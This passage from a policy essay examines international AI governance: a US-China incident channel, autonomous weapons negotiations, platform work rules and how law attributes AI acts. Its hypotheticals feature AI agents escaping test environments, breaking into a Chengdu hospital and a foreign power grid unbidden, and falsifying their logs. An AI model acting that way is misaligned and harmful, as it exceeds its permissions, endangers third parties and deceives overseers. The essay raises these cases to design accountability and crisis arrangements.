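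No government seems to have ordered these intrusions. Hugging Face and Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, but Chinese officials in their position would have had plenty. They would have seen hundreds of coordinated intrusions from a leading American AI company, with falsified logs, and most intelligence officers would have called that a state operation. The falsified logs are the worst part, because a company would normally use its logs to show that the intrusions were an accident.

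The norms fit such a case badly because states should not *intentionally* damage infrastructure or *knowingly* let others misuse their territory, and a government that had never heard of the agent has done neither. Whether the state or the company could still be legally responsible is a separate question. The norm on answering requests for help is more useful because once the victim's government has asked, the other government can no longer say it didn't know.

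A government that had ordered an attack could also use a new excuse, that a runaway AI agent was responsible, and its rival could not easily disprove it. An incident channel therefore has to let governments share evidence as well as reassurances.

### The US-China incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue between the United States and China in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes both commitments in two sentences, and little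 more is public.

China and the US also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) mentions separately from the AI channel. It is unclear how the two are related, which would matter if an AI agent got into a military network.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times, investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the channel. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted there, finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that an AI agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

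Bessent has been more specific about the dialogue than about the channel. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that he thought later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

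Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several events that should trigger a notification:

| Trigger | Proposed by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country | Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group | Could produce a flood of minor reports |
| An incident causes serious physical or economic harm | Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | The warning comes after the damage |
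| An incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, in which case leaders should hear quickly | Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution | Leaders would have to talk before anyone had the facts |

Sisson also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better because no government will report its own attack, although it might pass on a warning about criminals or terrorists.

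The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks offer one way to combine the triggers. A government assesses, roughly, whether an outbreak is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad, and could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two are true, it must notify the organisation within 24 hours of the assessment. For AI, officials could ask whether an incident did serious harm, whether the system exceeded its permissions, whether it reached the other country, and whether the other side might mistake it for an attack. An agent that deleted files inside its own laboratory would meet only the second criterion. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, but on a Chinese platform, would meet at least three, even if nobody was hurt.

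None of this works unless governments learn about incidents. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for telling the other country, and probably some dedicated technical staff. The United States has no such federal law for frontier AI. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators at most four hours to report a serious cyber incident. These rules apply more clearly to the victim of a breach than to the developer of an AI agent that caused one abroad. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, opposes a slowdown in AI development but has suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation,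 according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Incident reporting may therefore appeal to people who would reject a compute cap.

It is unclear whether the November round of the US-China AI dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site udn, gave its date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. No public account of the round seems to have appeared by early December. Xi and President Trump had met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in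 military decisions. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, and days before the leaders met, Washington had restricted remote access to some advanced chips.

### An agent disables a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that has to answer medical questions. The agent gets out of its test environment and looks for patient data in a hospital in Chengdu, with these results:

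| Beijing time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 02:00 | The agent enters the hospital's network and corrupts the patient records |
| 02:40 | Staff shut down the network, turn ambulances away and call the authorities |
| 06:00 | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers that the American company rents |
| 09:00 | The company notices and stops the agent |

It is now Sunday evening in Washington. If the company took the 24 hours that California allows in an emergency, it would tell an American authority at 09:00 on Tuesday. By then, Chinese officials would have known for 27 hours that the attack came from an American AI company, and nobody in Washington would have explained it to them. If federal law instead gave the company two hours, and officials needed another hour to check the report, they could notify Beijing at noon on Monday, still six hours after the Chinese investigators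 traced the traffic.

The victim will often learn of an incident first, so each side should be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as to report. At 06:00, a Chinese official could send the network addresses to Washington and ask whether an American company was using them. An American duty officer would then need the authority to call the company at once and to send a partial answer, because silence could look like guilt.

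The United States should send its first message without waiting for a full investigation. It could report when the agent got in, which systems it touched, whether any copies might still be running, and when it will send the next update. It should also include the technical traces hospital engineers need to find and block the agent, and the name of an expert they can call.

The hospital needs to know which software flaw the agent used, but that may be the hardest detail to share. Thousands of other hospitals, including American ones, may have the same flaw, and Chinese hackers could exploit it. American spies might also be using it. The safest course is probably to warn the software's maker immediately and tell the hospital how to protect itself without fully describing the flaw. Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

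Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation. The company could hand over records of the agent's connections, and Chinese investigators could compare them, second by second, with the hospital's own. If the agent had falsified its logs, records from the company that rented out the servers would be more convincing. Matching records would confirm which agent did it, but they wouldn't rule out that someone had told it to. To do that, the company would have to show the instructions it gave the agent, and even those could be forged. Chinese officials might learn more from what the Americans did next, such as whether they helped to restore the hospital's records.

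If the hospital were in Nairobi, the US-China channel would be no help. Kenyan officials could use the UN directory and hope that someone answered. The Call for Control asks governments to share incident reports, but it would not oblige anyone to reply. The rules for reporting nuclear accidents are a better model. In 1986, the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days after the explosion. Within five months, states had adopted a convention that requires parties to notify any country that a nuclear accident might affect. Governments could adopt a similar convention for AI incidents without agreeing on whether to slow AI development.

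### The 1963 hotline

Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The original hotline was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Each side wrote in its own language, because a written message gave the other side time to translate and think. Operators tested the line every hour.

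The hotline was useful during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israel attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, American aircraft took off to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI channel would similarly let a government explain something alarming before the other side draws its own conclusion.

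But Johnson commanded those aircraft and knew where they were. An official who has to explain a runaway AI agent may never have heard of it before and will depend on a private company for the facts. A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. The two countries had at least agreed on what kind of event worried them.

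China has been a more reluctant partner than the Soviet Union was. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* that Chinese officers refused to discuss crisis hotlines even when relations were better. They wanted concessions in return and argued that safeguards would encourage the United States to take more risks. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. The worry about encouraging risk is reasonable for naval patrols near China's coast, which the United States chooses to send. It is weaker for runaway AI agents, which neither government wants, although a laboratory might be a little less careful if it expected diplomats to settle any resulting dispute.

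The 1963 hotline was in service 71 days after the two governments signed the agreement. The AI channel was apparently still not working on 5 December 2026, after the same amount of time. The two sides can connect the line, staff it around the clock and start sending test messages before they agree on what counts as an incident.

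## Automated weapons and automated work

Diplomats have been negotiating over autonomous weapons for much longer than over AI incident channels. Since 2014 they have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an agreement on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding.

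An autonomous weapon uses sensors to find a target that matches a stored description. As A News explains, the person operating it may not know which target it will hit, or when or where. A drone doesn't count if a person chooses each target by remote control. Autonomous weapons don't need AI. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

It is hard to establish whether armies have used the newer kinds of automated weapons, because a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved its last attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) cites growing reports that they have, but Swissinfo reported before the November conference that neither the UN nor the Red Cross could confirm any case.

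### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can adequately control and those that target people, and regulate all others. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants much the same.

The ban on uncontrollable weapons follows from existing law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander can't do any of this without a fair idea of what the weapon will hit.

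The ban on targeting people would go further. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded is immediately protected, and a machine would have to recognise this. The ICRC also worries that police forces and armed groups would get hold of the weapons. It would ban any that are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines uses the same wording, which is fitting because a mine is about the simplest weapon that selects its own victim.

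Under the ICRC's proposed regulations, autonomous weapons that are not banned could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target when an army uses it to move soldiers, but it may be carrying commuters again by the time the weapon finds it. This limit would protect civilians well, but it would also make autonomous weapons nearly useless against insurgents in pickup trucks, so some armies would probably resist it.

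### What human control would require of a commander

Campaigners call for "meaningful human control", while American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither phrase specifies when the human has to act. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that negotiators were asked in 2025 whether a person could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects its target. If so, a commander could be considered in control without ever seeing what the weapon attacks.

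That kind of control can still be worth a lot. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy tanks, one civilian vehicle passes through each square kilometre every hour, and the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank:

| Limits the commander sets | Area searched | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km radius, 2 hours | 79 km² | 157 | 1.6 |
| 1 km radius, 15 minutes | 3 km² | 0.8 | 0.008 |

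Both missions use identical drones, but the second is 200 times less likely to lead to any particular mistake. To choose these limits well, the commander has to know how often the software fails in that weather and terrain, and roughly who is in the area. She should also be able to call the drones back if a convoy of refugees appears. This last requirement is the hardest to meet, because an enemy may jam the radio link, and armies want autonomous weapons partly because they keep working when the link is lost.

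Requiring a person to approve every strike would be stricter, but it would guarantee little if the person had no time to think. In March 2003, the software of an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The soldiers operating the battery had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both of the jet's crew. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, says the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war. One officer approving all of them would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many officers could share the work, but a treaty that required human approval would still have to specify how much time and information each approver needs.

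### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years to discuss the possible contents of an agreement. On 4 September 2026, it adopted a report by consensus. The report contains "elements", which create no legal duties, and the experts took no position on whether a future agreement should be binding.

The group's biggest achievement was probably a shared definition of the weapons. Sari (2026), a legal paper on target selection, quotes a version proposed by the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. Before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch said the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its makers designed it for, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone can fall outside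 the definition if officers pick out a particular column of tanks and send the drone against it, but it falls inside if they tell it to find tanks and it decides which ones to attack.

The rest of the report is weaker than the ICRC wanted:

| Issue | What the ICRC wanted | What the group agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that can't comply with the laws of war | Ban | Restrictions on these weapons |
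| Weapons that target people | Ban on development and use | No ban |
| Permitted targets | Only objects that are military by nature | No such limit |
| Role of humans | Detailed measures for judgement and control | A requirement for "control and human judgment", with some measures |
| Technical standards | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | References to these qualities removed, but people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |

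Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The group says the final version also drops ethical considerations and all references to the design and development of the weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The group also removed a paragraph from its earlier draft, the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), which had said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. At a meeting on 3 September, In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He left the subject for future negotiations.

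Earlier drafts required "human judgement and control". The final text changed this to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer modifies "control". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the surrounding text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, joined the consensus but recorded a long list of reservations. It does not accept that the phrase creates a new legal standard or requires constant direct control, and it opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding agreement. A government can therefore endorse human control in Geneva without changing what its armed forces do.

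### The November 2026 Review Conference

By September, 76 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, and 70 of them were parties to the weapons convention, a majority of its 128 members. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly's previous resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, had only asked the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The resolutions are not binding, but they show how isolated the opponents are.

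The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened on 16 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

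Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules, but diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks from the first day, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. China, Iran, Ukraine and other European states said they supported a new protocol or would consider one. China's position may mean less than it seems to, because in 2022 it proposed banning only weapons with an extreme set of features, including being impossible to stop after launch.

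The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding agreement. France's inclusion fits poorly with its statement in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, although it did not insist on one.

The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on different wording, which Yeni Şafak gives as "develop" and Antena 3 as "elaborate by consensus". During 2027 and 2028, the experts will develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. They will then recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

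Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to A News. Procedural disputes also prevented the parties from reviewing how they were carrying out the convention itself, an intended purpose of the conference.

The new mandate is a small step forward because the experts have to produce an instrument. Before, they only had to list what one might contain. But Russia can block the instrument in 2028 as easily as it blocked the mandate in 2026.

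### Whether existing law is enough

The United States argues that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a soldier or a machine picks the target, and the officers who order it are responsible. American officials have also long argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate, so an early ban might outlaw weapons that would have saved civilians. Russia makes a similar argument. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate sees no convincing reason for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own methods of human control.

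The ICRC agrees that existing law applies but considers it too general. For instance, the law requires a commander to take feasible precautions but does not specify whether she may send a weapon to hunt for people in a town for six hours, so each army would decide for itself. The ICRC therefore wants specific bans and limits in addition to the existing rules, and warns against an agreement that merely restates them. Governments accepted this reasoning in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers even though the laws of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. At the time, no army was known to have used the lasers in combat.

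The American argument is persuasive for a ship's missile defences, which fire at fast-moving metal objects over open sea and often have to react faster than a person can. It is much weaker for weapons that target people. Correctly identifying a soldier doesn't help if the software fails to notice that he is surrendering. The US delegation also told the preparatory meeting that the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. If governments still disagree about this after twelve years, the existing rules can hardly be clear to commanders.

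### Negotiating outside the convention

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons don't have to wait for Russia to agree. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has not produced a new limit on a weapon since the 1990s, and frustrated governments have twice negotiated treaties outside it. Canada invited other states to negotiate a landmine ban in October 1996, and they signed one 14 months later. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions in 2007, which produced a treaty in 2008. Campaigners quoted by Fortune (2021) suggested these processes as models for autonomous weapons.

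The General Assembly offers another route. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. China abstained from the vote but joined the treaty in 2020.

Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the weapons convention, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that favoured negotiations in September would be enough. But the article requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the original convention, which in practice means by consensus, so a single state could still veto a protocol at the conference.

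The landmine treaty is the best argument for negotiating outside the weapons convention. Recorded casualties fell by more than half in the fifteen years after states signed it, and even the United States, which never joined, largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades. An outside treaty could also cover police and border guards, whereas the weapons convention covers only armed conflict.

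But military powers could give up landmines without losing much military capability, whereas many of them now consider autonomous drones essential. Autonomy is also harder to ban because it is mostly software. A factory can make a drone that a person has to steer, and an engineer can later install a program that lets it choose its own targets. Inspectors could therefore count every drone in a warehouse and still not know which ones break the treaty.

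The landmine ban has also weakened under pressure. Al-Monitor (2026) mentions recent European withdrawals over threats from Russia. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left. They had accepted the ban when they felt safe, and they would probably be just as reluctant to give up autonomous weapons while Russia kept them.

India, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between several forums. Their concern is reasonable, because a treaty without the main manufacturers might mostly bind countries that weren't going to build the weapons. The most promising plan is probably to write strong text over the next two years, with as much Chinese support as possible, and take it to the General Assembly if Russia blocks it in 2028. This plan would also give opponents a reason to compromise before then, since they would have less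 influence over the text once it left Geneva.

### Nuclear weapons and other military decisions

The United States and China have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This was only a political declaration, and neither government can inspect the other's command systems, but both have good reason to keep to it.

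The 2024 statement covers only the final decision, but the information behind that decision may matter as much. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he distrusted the system. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning from a more impressive AI system might trust it too much, while still controlling the decision as the statement requires.

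President Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, during the Geneva conference. The evidence for it is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement to CNBC that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding.

If the understanding means what Bessent said, it covers far more than the nuclear statement, from choosing targets to planning a war. It is also much vaguer. An officer who switches on a swarm of drones in the morning is involved in a military decision, even if the drones choose every target for the rest of the day. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.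 Liao says the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, which would increase that pressure.

In Geneva, the American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that week, but it still hesitated to accept a binding treaty. The two leaders could make their understanding more useful by publishing a short list of decisions that a named officer has to make. They would not need the other 126 parties to agree.

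### Managers that are software

Workers face a milder version of the same problem when software makes decisions about hiring, pay and firing. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency where employers and workers vote alongside governments, adopted a convention on platform work, such as driving or delivering food through an app. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and according to Bot Populi, fourteen others abstained, including Britain, India and Japan.

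The convention also covers online work such as labelling data, so it would protect many of the people who help to train AI models. Three of its articles deal with automated management. Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), states must require platforms to:

- tell workers, before they start, that automated systems monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work, and how far this affects their conditions
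- use these systems responsibly and respect basic labour rights
- give workers who ask a written explanation of any significant decision that harms their working arrangements or access to work
- review, on request and where appropriate, decisions to withhold pay, suspend or close an account, or end the work

If an app closes a courier's account, the ILO's convention on platform work lets her ask for a written reason and a review, and the platform must have "appropriate human involvement" in handling her request. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) describes this as requiring a human in the loop, which is a little stronger than the wording supports. The convention does not say that a person must make the final decision or how long they must spend on it. An employee who approves hundreds of closures an hour might satisfy the requirement for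 human involvement, unless national law is stricter. Platforms also don't have to reveal how their software works, and states must protect commercially sensitive information.

The convention takes effect twelve months after two states ratify it, so it could enter into force before late 2027 only if two had ratified it by the end of 2026. States may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they explain why. Leaving is harder than leaving most arms control treaties because a state must wait until the convention has been in force for ten years and then give a year's notice.

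The convention's biggest limitation is that it applies only to platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers, in which 90% of those in the United States and an average of 79% in the European countries worked at firms that used software to manage staff in some way. A warehouse worker whose employer uses a program to set her shifts gets nothing from the convention, even if a courier managed by a similar program gets an explanation and a review. Wolters Kluwer argues that governments could use the same rules as a benchmark for other workplaces. That seems sensible, since the harm to a worker is much the same whether or not the employer is a platform.

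### Job losses and the gains from automation

No international agreement specifically covers jobs lost to AI. The platform convention asks states to promote decent work and the development of skills, but a taxi driver replaced by a self-driving car has no claim under it. An older ILO convention, from 1982, requires employers to consult workers' representatives before dismissing people for technological reasons. Only about 35 states have ratified it, not including the United States or China. It also doesn't require anyone to pay for the losses.

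No agreement shares the gains from automated work between countries, although those gains may be very uneven. If a company in California sells an AI system that replaces a call centre in Manila, wages that workers used to spend in the Philippines become revenue in the United States. The American government can tax the company's profits and retrain American workers, but the Philippine government has more unemployed people and less tax revenue to help them with.

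One proposal is a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. For example, a company might promise 1% of annual profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of anything above that. If it made $2 trillion, it would owe $209 billion, with $9 billion from the first band and $200 billion from the second. Companies might sign because they would owe nothing unless they became enormously rich. But a company that rich would also have excellent lawyers and a lot of political influence, so the promise might be hard to enforce without government backing.

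Governments could instead agree to tax AI companies and share the revenue. Their recent experience with corporate tax is discouraging. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American groups from its main parts after pressure from Washington. A tax on AI profits would fall mostly on American companies too. Poorer countries would have more bargaining power if they negotiated the safety rules and the sharing of gains together, because the leading AI states would need their cooperation to track chips and find hidden data centres.

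## How international law treats AI systems today

International law treats an AI system as an object, like a ship or a missile. Governments disagree about how closely people must control a weapon or management software, but they have repeatedly agreed that the machine itself is never responsible for what it does. It is harder to determine which state, company or person is responsible, especially when the system causes harm that nobody intended.

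### Who can hold rights and duties

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in a legal system, and an entity that has it is a legal person. In international law, states have the most complete version. They can make treaties, bring claims against each other and owe each other compensation. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from LawAI, describes how other entities have gained narrower sets of rights and duties:

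| Entity | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| International organisations | Can make treaties and have some immunities | Must stay within their powers |
| Individuals | Human rights and protection for foreign investments | Must not commit international crimes |
| Armed groups | Few, unless states recognise them as belligerents | Must obey the laws of war |
| Companies | Can bring some claims against states | Almost none |
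| AI systems | None | None |

(The paper is wrong that companies can't apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The oil company Yukos won about €1.9 billion from Russia there in 2014.)

International organisations gained their position in international law through a case about the murder of a UN mediator. In September 1948, members of a Zionist armed group killed Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem. A state could claim compensation if another state wronged one of its citizens, but it was unclear whether the UN could do the same for someone who worked for it. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, which answered in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949).

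The UN Charter did not explicitly give the organisation international legal personality, so the judges inferred it from the organisation's tasks. Its members had given it work that it could not do without acting in its own name, so they must have meant it to have the necessary legal capacity. The judges added that the UN was not a state and that legal persons need not all have the same rights. They also allowed the UN to bring claims against non-members, which then included Israel. The founding members made up the vast majority of the world's states, so other states had to accept the legal personality they had given the UN.

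States could in principle create a legal status for AI systems in the same way, by treaty or through long practice. But the UN is an organisation of governments that acts through human officials, and every other entity in the table with rights or duties also consists of people. No treaty has given an AI system a task that requires legal personality.

### Personality in one country's law

National law grants legal personality more freely than international law does. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) explains that most legal systems recognise human beings as natural persons and also create juridical persons, mainly companies. India has extended legal personality to temples, and New Zealand to a river. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) argues that even in the river's case, the legal person is really an organisation of humans with rights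 and duties concerning the river.

Alexander and colleagues found that AI systems counted as objects in every jurisdiction that had ruled on their status. When an object causes harm, courts usually look for a person to hold responsible, such as the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of a dog. A lawsuit can name an object as the defendant without making it a legal person. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the court was deciding what should happen to the wine, not whether the casks were liable for damages. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but Chesterman calls this a publicity stunt.

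A state can create a new kind of legal person in its own law without a treaty. Chesterman thinks that if one state gave AI systems some kind of legal personality, others would probably recognise it. Courts already recognise foreign companies in this way. A company registered in Delaware can sue in Paris, although no French official approved its creation.

Suppose a small country let AI systems register as legal persons, and one of them sold software to a German firm that refused to pay. A German court would have to decide whether the seller legally existed. It could refuse to recognise the seller on the ground that doing so would be contrary to German public policy, but the firm would then keep the software without paying. After a few rulings in favour of such sellers, AI systems might own property and enforce contracts in countries whose parliaments had never voted on whether to allow it.

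Even if a state gave AI systems legal personality under its own law, they would still have none in international law, just as a Delaware company cannot sign an arms control treaty. International recognition has sometimes spread from one state to others. Italy recognised the Holy See's sovereignty over Vatican City in 1929, and other states widely accept that the Holy See can make treaties. But popes had been exchanging ambassadors with kings for centuries by then, so this is a weak precedent for AI systems.

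### What governments have agreed so far

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics addresses the legal status of AI systems most directly. It calls on states to ensure that ultimate responsibility always lies with natural or legal persons, and states that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". States apply the recommendation voluntarily. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) notes that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance, which the recommendation opposes. The United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted the recommendation.

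In 2019, the United States, China and Russia all accepted the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, under which humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another principle requires a responsible chain of human command. Article 36 (2019), a British disarmament group, thought this was useful to affirm but should arguably be obvious. It noted that even campaigners forget it when they complain that autonomous weapons can't apply the rule on proportionality, because applying that rule is the commander's job. The principles are not binding, and they don't specify who is responsible when a weapon does something unexpected.

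The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, gave a more practical answer for contracts in a model law it adopted in July 2024, which states can copy into their own legislation. Governments endorsed it without a vote in the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree to whom an automated action is attributed. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

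For example, if a hospital's purchasing software orders 10,000 beds instead of 100, the hospital has placed the order. Under an optional article, the supplier can't rely on that order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that the hospital didn't expect it. In the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. The drafters avoided the word "decision" in one article because it might imply otherwise.

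The model law covers only contracts and leaves liability to other law. But it shows that a legal system can attribute an act to a party without determining the state of mind of the software or anyone else.

### A power cut caused by a ministry, a contractor or a firm

Suppose an AI agent's job is to prevent power cuts in country A. It breaks into the electricity network of neighbouring country B and cuts off a city's power so that more flows to A. Nobody told it to do this. B wants to hold A responsible.

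A legal analysis would start with attribution, the rule that treats an act as the act of a particular state, company or person. The main rules for states are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely accept them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that states consider binding.

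If A's energy ministry runs the agent, A is almost certainly responsible. A state answers for its ministries and other organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and attribution does not depend on anybody's intentions. A's lawyers might argue, as some lawyers do, that software cannot act for a state, because the commission's commentary says an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". *Treaty-Following AI* replies that a requirement of "some" human action is easily satisfied, since people at the ministry would have chosen the agent, given it a goal and put it to work. That is the better reading, because otherwise a government could escape its obligations by automating its departments.

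Attributing the contractor's conduct to A is harder. If a law gives the contractor public powers, such as rationing electricity, what it does in that role counts as A's conduct, even if it exceeds those powers. If the contractor is an ordinary supplier, B has to show that it acted on A's instructions or under A's direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986. It did not hold the United States responsible for individual crimes by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua because the United States, which had trained, armed and financed the rebels, had not effectively controlled the operations in which the crimes took place. By that standard, a ministry that hired a company to prevent power cuts probably did not control an intrusion it did not know about.

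*Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state has effective control over its AI agents because it supplies their computing power and can stop them at any moment. This argument is decent for an agent that runs on a ministry's own computers, but much weaker if a contractor rents the computers and the ministry sees only a weekly report.

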